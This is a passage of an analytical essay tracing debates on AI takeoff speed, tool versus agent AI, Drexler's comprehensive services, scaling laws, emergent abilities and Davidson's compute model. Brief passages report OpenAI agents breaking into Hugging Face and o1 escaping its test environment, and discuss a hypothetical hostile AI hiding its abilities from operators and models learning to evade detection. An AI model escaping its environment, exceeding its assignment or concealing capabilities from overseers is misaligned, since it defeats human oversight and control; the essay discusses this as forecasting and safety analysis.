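If recalcitrance is constant, the yearly gain doubles about every 17 months. If it rises, the yearly gain settles at about 5 points. If it falls, the equation gives infinite ability about 17 months after the crossover, so one of the assumptions has to fail before then. Once the system does nearly all the work, constant recalcitrance corresponds to returns to research effort (*r*) equal to 1, rising recalcitrance to *r* below 1, and falling recalcitrance to *r* above 1.

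The formula shows what a forecaster needs to know, but in 2014 nobody could measure recalcitrance. The formula also doesn't specify what kind of AI supplies the effort. Bostrom was thinking of a self-improving seed AI, but ten thousand separate programs working under human direction could contribute just as much to *O*.

### Why competition might favour agents

Gwern argues that agents would beat tools even if tools never misbehaved, partly because waiting for a person slows decisions. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, no improvement to the program can make the decision more than twice as fast while the person remains involved.

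The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong move.

The rest of the argument is that systems that act also learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program must find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. With doses picked at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 labelled examples. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs about 10, because each test halves the range. In general, for a permitted error ε, the number of examples falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

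Some skills are almost impossible to learn without acting. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program that only studied the record would have nothing to imitate. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and try again. AlphaGo, the Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

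Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back, and much of the worry about agents is that they may not learn this.

Gwern also defines actions very broadly, including a network's choice of which part of an image to examine more closely. A program can make many such choices and still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. AlphaGo learned by acting, but it could only play Go. The argument about learning is good evidence that developers will train AI by letting it act, but much weaker evidence that the finished product has to act freely. The argument about cost matters more for that second claim.

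### Research as a set of services

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that self-improving AI is harder to build than limited AI, reversing an earlier claim. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a model called comprehensive AI services, in which each service performs a bounded task for a client, using bounded time and resources. The client may be a person or another program.

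Drexler's core argument is that advances in AI let people automate human tasks bit by bit, and that this includes the tasks people still do in AI research. Those tasks include developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. At the time, programs were already finding better network designs, though people still had to define what the programs searched through.

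Suppose one service designs training algorithms and another tests them. When they find a better algorithm, developers use it to train new versions of both. The next round goes faster, although neither service has rewritten itself. In this model, recursive improvement happens across the whole research field rather than within a single system.

A self-improving agent would need the same research skills, packed into one autonomous program. Drexler concluded that such an agent is strictly harder to build and would also come later. A system has to be good at AI development before it can improve itself, and its developers would use that skill to speed up their ordinary research first. Karnofsky had argued much the same about tools, but Drexler explained where the research ability would come from.

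Drexler expected automated research to reach a pace with "no obvious limits", and he warned that extreme risks might arrive sooner than people expected. He still thought people could stay in charge, because basic research produces building blocks that don't act on the world directly. People would concentrate on the applications, where finding out what customers want is part of the job.

Broad ability also comes from the whole set of services. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers combines vision, planning and speech, and a larger system can combine many more parts. When a new kind of task comes up, the development services build a new service for it. In Drexler's view, the ability to do this for any task is general intelligence.

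He separated the ability to learn from the ability to perform. People call a child intelligent for what the child can learn, and an expert intelligent for what the expert can do. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a fixed version. This separation answers much of Gwern's argument about learning, since AlphaGo's developers could let it learn by playing and then freeze the result.

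### One system or many

The most important objection to Drexler is that one general system may be cheaper than many services. Ngo made this argument in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several months of conversations with Drexler. People use mostly the same mental faculties for very different jobs. If services also need similar faculties, building those faculties separately for each service would be wasteful. A general system that learned new tasks as quickly as a person would also avoid the cost of retraining.

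Ngo doubted that many tasks divide neatly. When he wrote about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of them that changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. An AI might well have internal parts, but he expected parts that emerged in training to work better than parts people had designed and could understand. By 2019, systems trained as a whole were already beating systems assembled from hand-designed pieces.

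Drexler replied that putting everything into one agent hides the complexity without removing it. The agent would still need the equivalent of every service, plus a way to coordinate them. Separate services also save resources. A central developer can pool the experience of a whole fleet of cars and send the improved software to all of them, and a translation program doesn't need the ability to design aircraft. Developers can also test parts separately and use some to find faults in others.

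A service may still need very broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, which would benefit from a deep understanding of psychology, history and chemistry, even though the program only turns one text into another. This shows that a knowledgeable system can have a bounded job. But it also supports Ngo's argument, because a developer who has built a system with all that knowledge can probably add a second job with little extra effort.

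Ngo also expected competition to push people out of decision-making, because a company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. Someone might then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. He thought AI would take over tactical decisions where seconds matter, but that leaders would have much less reason to hand over strategy, because strategic decisions allow more time, the stakes are higher, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest one.

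Something also has to combine the services. Ngo argued that a program able to direct them at any task would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans, making it look a lot like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Drexler would presumably build the coordinator out of bounded services too, which raises the question of cost again.

Ngo and Drexler were closer on what comes first. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything better than people. He mainly disagreed about what would happen after that. Drexler accepted that there is no clear boundary between services and agents, and thought people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it. He hoped that highly capable security services would exist by then.

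### Checked against the agents of 2026

Some of these predictions can't be tested yet. Three concern systems beyond those of 2026: Ngo's unified agents that eventually overtake services, Drexler's security services that keep such agents in check, and Yudkowsky's doubts about a superhuman planner that doesn't improve itself. Testing Bostrom's ratio requires measurements of effort and progress, not just evidence that agents exist.

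Karnofsky's forecast describes how many people use chatbots. They ask a question, read the answer and decide what to do. But companies also build agents that execute their own commands, as Yudkowsky and Gwern expected. The separation Karnofsky relied on still exists, because a language model only writes a command and another program runs it, so developers could require a person to approve each command first. But approving every test that Claude ran on Anthropic's crashing training jobs would probably have taken up much of the time saved. Karnofsky was more accurate about self-improvement, since the systems that now help with AI research are general language models that were already useful for many other things.

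Gwern was partly right about learning. Language models now learn partly from their own attempts at problems, but they first gained their broad knowledge by predicting text, which is closer to Gwern's description of a tool.

Drexler was right that AI research could be automated piece by piece, without a program that rewrites itself. OpenAI's division of research between people and agents also resembles his split between strategy and tactics. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing that the first truly powerful AI would be a collection of interacting services. Drexler writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that systems with many components have become dominant and that "agentic" software mostly carries out assigned tasks.

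That is true of how companies organise the work, but less true of the systems that do it. The same general model can translate, write code and investigate a technical fault, depending on its instructions. Bostrom and Ngo were closer to the truth on this point, since developers found it worthwhile to build one broad system and give it many jobs.

Drexler also expected a narrow assignment to restrain a system. He wrote that components optimised for a task would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had a bounded assignment, but it didn't restrain them. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives an earlier example, in which OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Drexler had warned that services working together might develop unintended agent-like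 behaviour, and called for more research on how to prevent it.

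## 2018–2021: Whether a weaker version always comes first

Drexler's forecast assumed that AI research divides into bounded tasks, but Paul Christiano's argument for gradual progress applies to any kind of AI, including a single general agent. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If the final system could transform the world, a slightly worse one could transform it almost as much. The economy would therefore be changing very fast before anyone had a superintelligence.

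Yudkowsky answered the essay line by line in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano directly. The transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) mostly covers the years before superintelligence, because both expected superintelligence itself to change everything.

### From a slightly worse AI to a changed economy

Christiano's argument depends on many people trying to build general AI. He expected companies to see it coming and spend heavily on it, which would leave few easy improvements for a latecomer to find. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, half that money would have paid for an AI that could merely transform the world, and its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. Someone would almost certainly have built that earlier system. The same reasoning applies to each system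 before it, back to systems of modest value.

One reply is that a single ability, usually said to be the ability to learn any subject, separates powerful AI from weak AI, and that an AI either has it or lacks it. Christiano answered that if this ability is so valuable, designers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it, so it will first appear in systems that are weak in other ways. He made a similar argument about self-improvement. If an AI could improve itself from ordinary ability to superintelligence in a day, an AI built years earlier should have been able to do it in a month, and would have become superintelligent first.

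This is a good argument against an overnight jump, but it assumes that people use each system as soon as it becomes useful. Christiano accepted this, and thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day started.

Christiano's test turns the argument into a prediction that output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. If output grew by 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in successive years, it would double over the four years, and the takeoff would count as slow even if output doubled again in the fifth year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone.

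Christiano expected AI research to accelerate too. Once AI had doubled the whole field's speed, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit into a single year.

### The company without a sales department

Human evolution is the obvious counterexample. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* estimates that the steps from chimpanzee to human took about seven million years, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. AI research began in the mid-1950s, so the same fraction of its history is about one year. Alexander calls the comparison forced. Still, a chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy, so an AI that followed this path would fail Christiano's test.

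As Christiano objected, evolution wasn't selecting for technology. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs better and better products but has no sales department. When the chief executive creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because nobody had tried to sell anything before. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they should already have made any easy change that would make those systems far more useful.

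Yudkowsky granted that AI developers aim for general ability, which evolution didn't, and that this should change the curve somewhat. But he argued that evolution had selected human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and that after relatively few genetic changes those brains could also build nuclear power plants. He concluded that some designs must gain a great many abilities at once, and that AI researchers could come across one.

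That seems right, but it doesn't settle which comes first. Developers could find such a design before or after they have built many useful lesser systems, depending on which designs they try and how hard they look. Evolution produced different designs and didn't select them for usefulness to people, so it is weak evidence of a jump in AI.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

Christiano's argument also relies on history, because most technologies seem to improve in small steps. The research group AI Impacts looked for exceptions in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020). The researchers gathered suggestions of sudden progress, chose measures with historical data, and calculated how many years ahead of schedule each new record was. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress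 in five, a jump of 95 years. They called jumps of at least 100 years large, and they judged separately whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to mean much.

They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, but only ten events caused jumps that were both large and clear:

| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
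|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude that a man-made object reached | 227 |
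| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

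About a third of the trends contained a large, clear jump. That share is closer to an upper bound than an estimate, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count in which 12 of 50 technologies had big jumps. It estimates that about 4 of the 50 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, and adds that even this may be too many.

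The size of a jump also depends on the trend one expected. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that British warships had been following. *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent check, puts the jump at about 40 years.

Some of the jumps came from gradual progress crossing a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet. They got faster and flew further every year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. That plane crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. AI could likewise improve steadily on a measure that few people follow, then cause a sudden jump in one that everybody cares about. Such a jump can still be predictable.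 Grace thinks someone who followed rocket speeds could have forecast the jump caused by ballistic missiles.

The study also partly supports Christiano. Jumps were much more common in features that weren't a technology's main purpose. The 16 trends in such product features, like the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same energy. AI companies compete to make their products useful, and progress on a technology's main purpose seems to be smoother.

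However, a jump often marks the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

Two of the trends concerned AI: chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. Neither had a jump of ten years or more. But two trends are a very small sample, and the finished cases don't include Go, one of Yudkowsky's main examples.

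### Weaker versions that change nothing

Yudkowsky agreed that weaker versions come first, but objected that a system can contain 95% of the technology and have almost none of the effect. The first nuclear pile that could sustain a reaction came only an hour after one that almost could. The Wright brothers' prototypes weren't planes that flew 80% slower. He also asked which cryptocurrency had used nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

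A weaker version may fail to attract money. A company might have a slightly worse AI in its laboratory and do little with it until the next version produces a result exciting enough to persuade the board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. Yudkowsky thought an AI might hardly work until its builders learned of one missing technique. Christiano replied that this happens constantly to individual projects but rarely to the best systems in a field, because their builders have already found the easy gains.

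Regulators may also keep a weaker version out of the economy. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it, so an AI that did the design in an hour would barely affect output. He imagined a company whose technology could drive a car perfectly well but ended the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computers, and that it was unlikely that every country would refuse all of this.

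Yudkowsky's point about regulation is a persuasive objection to the output test, because world output could stay on trend while AI became far more capable. But a weaker AI that regulators keep off the market still exists, and its builders can use it for their own research without anyone's approval.

An AI could also hide its weaker versions' abilities from people. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, it has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before acting, because its operators would notice the rest. A small gain in ability would then cause a large change in behaviour. Alexander gives the example of a hostile AI whose IQ doubles every six months. It has reached 200 and needs 800 to build a superweapon, so its best plan is to pretend to be less intelligent for a year. This scenario requires an AI that already has hostile goals and can plan around the people watching it,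 so it explains why a jump might surprise people but is not a reason to expect such an AI early.

Yudkowsky again compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny increase in the multiplication factor can turn a dying reaction into a growing one. Christiano asked why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its ability in ten seconds. He expected AI to overtake them when it was about as fast as they were, just as cultural evolution overtook biological evolution when it became equally fast.

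Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research well enough for this to mean anything, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls, or how much results improve for a fixed budget. Neither measure is perfect, but without some measure it is also hard to say that progress has jumped.

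In 2008, Yudkowsky worried most that programmers would produce a superintelligence without intending to. In his conversations with Christiano, he instead expected an explicit project to build general AI, because he thought it "rather easier to build an AGI on purpose than by accident". He still expected a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale. Its builders would know what kind of system they were trying to build, but the consequences could still surprise them.

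### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind rated the strongest earlier programs at about 1,900 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. It rated the October 2015 version of AlphaGo at 3,144 and the version that beat Lee five months later at 3,739. That gap implies that the newer version would win about 97% of games against the older one.

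In 2017 DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days it reached an Elo rating of 5,185.

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a clear case of familiar techniques producing an unfamiliar result. Its technical precursors had progressed steadily, and it added only a little to standard machine learning methods, but it broke the trend in Go playing strength.

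Christiano explained AlphaGo's jump by saying that individual programmers had written the best Go programs until a large laboratory took an interest. He thought AlphaGo was only a few years ahead of the trend and that the jump would mostly disappear if ratings were plotted against research spending. He hadn't checked this in detail and called it more of a prediction than an explanation. If he was right, a similar jump couldn't easily happen with general AI, because many companies would already be spending as much as they could. He put spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to reach trillions. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

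The spending explanation is plausible, but even if it is right, people who followed Go in 2015 experienced a jump, whatever a later graph might show. A similar jump can happen in a field that looks crowded if somebody enters it with a hundred times the budget. Whether this could happen in general AI depends heavily on how many well-funded companies are already working on it, and far more were doing so in 2021 than had ever worked on Go.

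AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are weaker evidence of a sudden takeoff than they seem. Three days is how long the finished method took to run on the computers DeepMind used. With a tenth of the computers it would have taken much longer, and finding the method took people years of research. AlphaGo Zero also only played board games. Even if its result was a genuine jump, the system was limited, so the result doesn't suggest that a general system is easier to reach.

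### What they were willing to bet

Christiano argued for gradual progress, but Alexander reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He put the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky described at perhaps 10% to 20%. Yudkowsky gave no comparable figure for takeoff, but he considered it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come first.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, since both expected most trends to continue in the near term. One candidate was Codex, the programming model that OpenAI released in 2021. Christiano expected it to start at less than $10 million a year in revenue and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have the right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky couldn't claim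 credit for either outcome if his view allowed both. The criticism is fair, although a forecaster can honestly be uncertain about products and still have a firm view about where the technology ends up.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also considered betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve against political opposition, and said that such growth, if it clearly came from AI, would look like the start of what Christiano had forecast. Christiano pointed out that the bet was flawed because Yudkowsky couldn't win it until the world had ended.

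Yudkowsky and Christiano both forecast whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, while Christiano initially put it below 4%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The result was at least four times as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's, so it is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though limited because it comes from a single question. It does not refute the argument that a weaker version comes first, because Christiano had said that an AI could win gold well before AI had a massive effect on the economy.

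### A weaker AI can still be general

Christiano's argument makes it unlikely that the first very valuable AI will be one that improves itself overnight. That could happen only if every slightly worse system were useless or nobody bothered to build it, and neither is easy to believe in a field with many well-funded competitors.

However, that useful AI need not be limited, because a slightly worse general agent is still a general agent. Christiano's reasoning applies equally to a series of narrow tools, a growing collection of services, or one broad system that improves a little every year. It supports Drexler on the order of events but doesn't help decide between his separate services and the single system that Ngo expected.

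The interval between useful AI and superintelligence could also be short. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that Christiano's gradual takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream forecast, so settling his dispute with Yudkowsky would change relatively little about what AI safety researchers should do.

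Earlier, weaker systems would give people something to practise on, but only if people recognised the problems and acted on them. Christiano expected the world to be alarmed well before the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, complaining that rich countries stopped rushing to build vaccine factories once they had mostly secured their own supply, even though the waves were fairly predictable. He expected an early AI to learn to avoid the particular actions its operators would detect as bad, which the operators would probably take as a sign that the AI was good. If one company did become worried enough to stop, he expected another to carry on.

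## 2020–2024: Language models arrive through scale

While Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing, AI companies were building general language models trained on human writing. The models improved mostly because companies spent more on them, and no small team had to discover how intelligence works.

### Predicting the loss

Developers measure a language model's mistakes by its loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the token (word fragment) that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and developers average this over a lot of text. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), the amount of training text or the compute.

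Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of many sizes and found that the loss fell along smooth curves, with some of the trends holding across a more than ten-million-fold range. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, given enough text. The network's shape mattered much less, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

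Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). They tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

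Their formula for the loss *L* has a fixed part, a part that shrinks as the number of parameters *N* grows, and a part that shrinks as the number of training tokens *D* grows. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 / *D*^0.3658

The formula gives these results for the two models, and for a Chinchilla with ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which would take a hundred times the compute:

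| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Chinchilla with 100 times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

A hundred times the compute lowers the loss by only 4.4%, which raises the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token from 13.9% to 15.2%. But the part of the loss that better training can remove falls by more than half.

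The last row is a rough extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's forecasts got worse as the gap between the small training runs and the large ones widened. Developers also no longer aim for Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they now train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run.

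### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, developers couldn't predict what a model would be able to do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text tests any one skill. For example, a model could go from failing at addition to doing it reliably while its loss hardly changed.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of mostly three-digit sums, and four- and five-digit sums required 175 billion. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only once models had around 100 billion parameters.

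Developers also misjudged why a model failed at a task. GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, later managed the task without the design changes they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a completely correct answer rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers will show a jump, although the underlying skill improved steadily. Quanta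 Magazine reported that when the three researchers scored addition by how much of the answer was right, the improvement was gradual and predictable.

Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this themselves. On six tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they pointed out that scores also jump on multiple-choice tests, which don't have long answers in which small errors add up.

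Later work supports them on some tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two multiple-choice exams by the probability the model gave to the right answer, a measure that can rise smoothly. The scores still began to improve only after the training loss fell below a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a network can't solve without a minimum number of layers.

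The choice of score explains some of the jumps, but probably not all of them. Scores that give no credit for partly correct answers also matter in practice, since a program with one wrong line may not run. Someone tracking the accuracy of single steps could have predicted some of these jumps, much as Grace thought someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump from ballistic missiles. The jumps were also much smaller than the one Yudkowsky had in mind. Each concerned a particular skill or technique, and the models that showed them had usually cost far more to train than the ones before.

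### Useful before superhuman

Language models became useful early because so much human work already exists as text. A network trained to predict the next token in contracts, French novels and computer programs has to learn some law, French and programming. Users could then describe a task, perhaps with a few examples, and the model would attempt it without further training. Wei and colleagues note that developers hadn't explicitly trained the models on these tasks and probably didn't know all the tasks the models could do.

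The same training does much less to push a model beyond human ability. It rewards the model for predicting what the author wrote, including the author's mistakes, so an answer better than the author's can score worse. Hoffmann and colleagues say the fixed part of the loss formula should correspond to the unpredictability of human text. A perfect predictor would therefore reach the minimum loss by writing as people do.

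This isn't a strict ceiling. A model is trained on far more text than any person could read, so it can hold more knowledge than any single author, and predicting an expert's next step may take skills the expert doesn't have. But little text shows how to do things nobody can do yet.

AlphaGo had also imitated human players first and then improved by playing against itself. Language models took the second step several years after they became useful. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes reasoning models that learn from rewards and search for a solution while answering. If developers had found a way to train AI to learn everything by trial and error from the start, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, there might have been no period when AI was useful but mostly below expert level.

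### Davidson's takeoff model

Since AI's ability now seemed to grow with compute, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy tried to calculate how long a takeoff would last. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson thought the AI of 2023 could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

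The model measures progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips:

effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

If a company triples its spending, buys chips that do 1.5 times as much per dollar and doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, its effective compute rises ninefold.

Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. The evidence is weak and conflicting. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that going from 20% to full automation would take two more improvements of that size, or about 100,000 times as much compute. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggested a gap of only about 100 times. Companies also find it hard to hand over part of a job, so an AI that can readily do a fifth of the work may not be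 far from one that can do all of it. But AI may be much better suited to some tasks than others, which would widen the gap. He thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible.

With human effort alone, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, and the gap would take about eight years to cross. A more careful simulation gave twelve years, or about five when it included AI's help with research and the rest of the economy.

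If AI does half of all research tasks at least as well as people did, researchers can move to the other half and put twice as much work into each remaining task, so research at least doubles in speed. A very large number of AIs would speed it up further, until the tasks that people still do limit the pace. Davidson estimated that limit at eight times the original speed. In general, if AI does a share *x* of the tasks, the speed-up lies between 1/(1 − *x*) and, with his best guess for the bottleneck, 1/(1 − *x*)³. That is 1.25 to 2 times at 20% automation and 4 to 64 times at 75%. The full model adds another limit, because researchers need physical compute to test their ideas.

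He then ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. These are the lengths of the takeoff in years, including a second set of runs in which full automation takes far less compute:

| Percentile | Main simulation | With much lower compute requirements | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

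His own range is wider because the model leaves out sudden jumps and various practical delays. He gave about a 6% chance of a substantial jump around the human level. He expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation.

The compute needed for full automation affects the result most. If it is low, the gap can't be very large, and companies can cross much of it just by using a bigger share of the world's chips. The size of the gap has the second-largest effect, followed by how much researchers duplicate one another's work as their numbers grow, and then by the returns to software research.

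A wider gap makes the takeoff longer but can bring full automation sooner. If the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap means the 20% system needs less compute, so it arrives earlier and has more time to speed up research. Raemon's argument that a smooth takeoff may take less calendar time relies on the same effect.

The model shows that progress could be very fast even without jumps. It can't show that there will be no jumps, because it assumes that ability improves continuously. It also doesn't favour either limited or general AI. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the draft, Davidson says the AI at the end could be one system or many working together.

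Parts of Davidson's model are now out of date. It has no input for training data or practice exercises, which recent progress in mathematics and coding has depended on. It did allow for longer thinking. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the AI model 30 times larger. Reasoning models have since made it routine to use more computation on answering a question instead of building a larger model. Measurements inside AI companies have also replaced his estimates of how much AI would speed up research.

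### Damage to both camps

The compute needed to train large language models counted against Yudkowsky's picture of a small team with one computer. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, or about a million years on a computer doing ten billion operations a second. His desktop estimate was for running a mind, which takes much less compute than training one. The same computer could have run GPT-3 at about one token every 35 seconds, if its memory could hold the model, but someone would still have had to train it first. A completely different method might need far less compute, but nobody found one in these years.

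Language models also weakened the case for expecting many narrow tools. Ngo had expected one general system to be cheaper than Drexler's many separate services, and training on general text worked that way, since a single run made Chinchilla better than Gopher across a wide range of subjects. This also fits Yudkowsky's argument that whoever can build one humanlike skill is close to building many.

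Hanson was right that ability could depend on a huge amount of accumulated content. But developers didn't have to build hundreds of specific kinds of learning separately, because one training method covered most of them.

These models were still limited in one respect, because they had hardly any autonomy unless someone connected them to tools. They were closer to Karnofsky's idea of a tool that answers questions in every field than to a self-improving agent or a collection of specialised services.

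The period also supports Christiano's view, since people were using weaker models years before the stronger ones arrived. Progress was close to the smooth rise towards average human ability that Yudkowsky had thought less likely than an accidental explosion. The general models of 2024 were not yet good enough to test his claim that programmers couldn't keep improving AI in the same way past the level of the smartest humans.

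## 2025–2026: The case for limited AI restated

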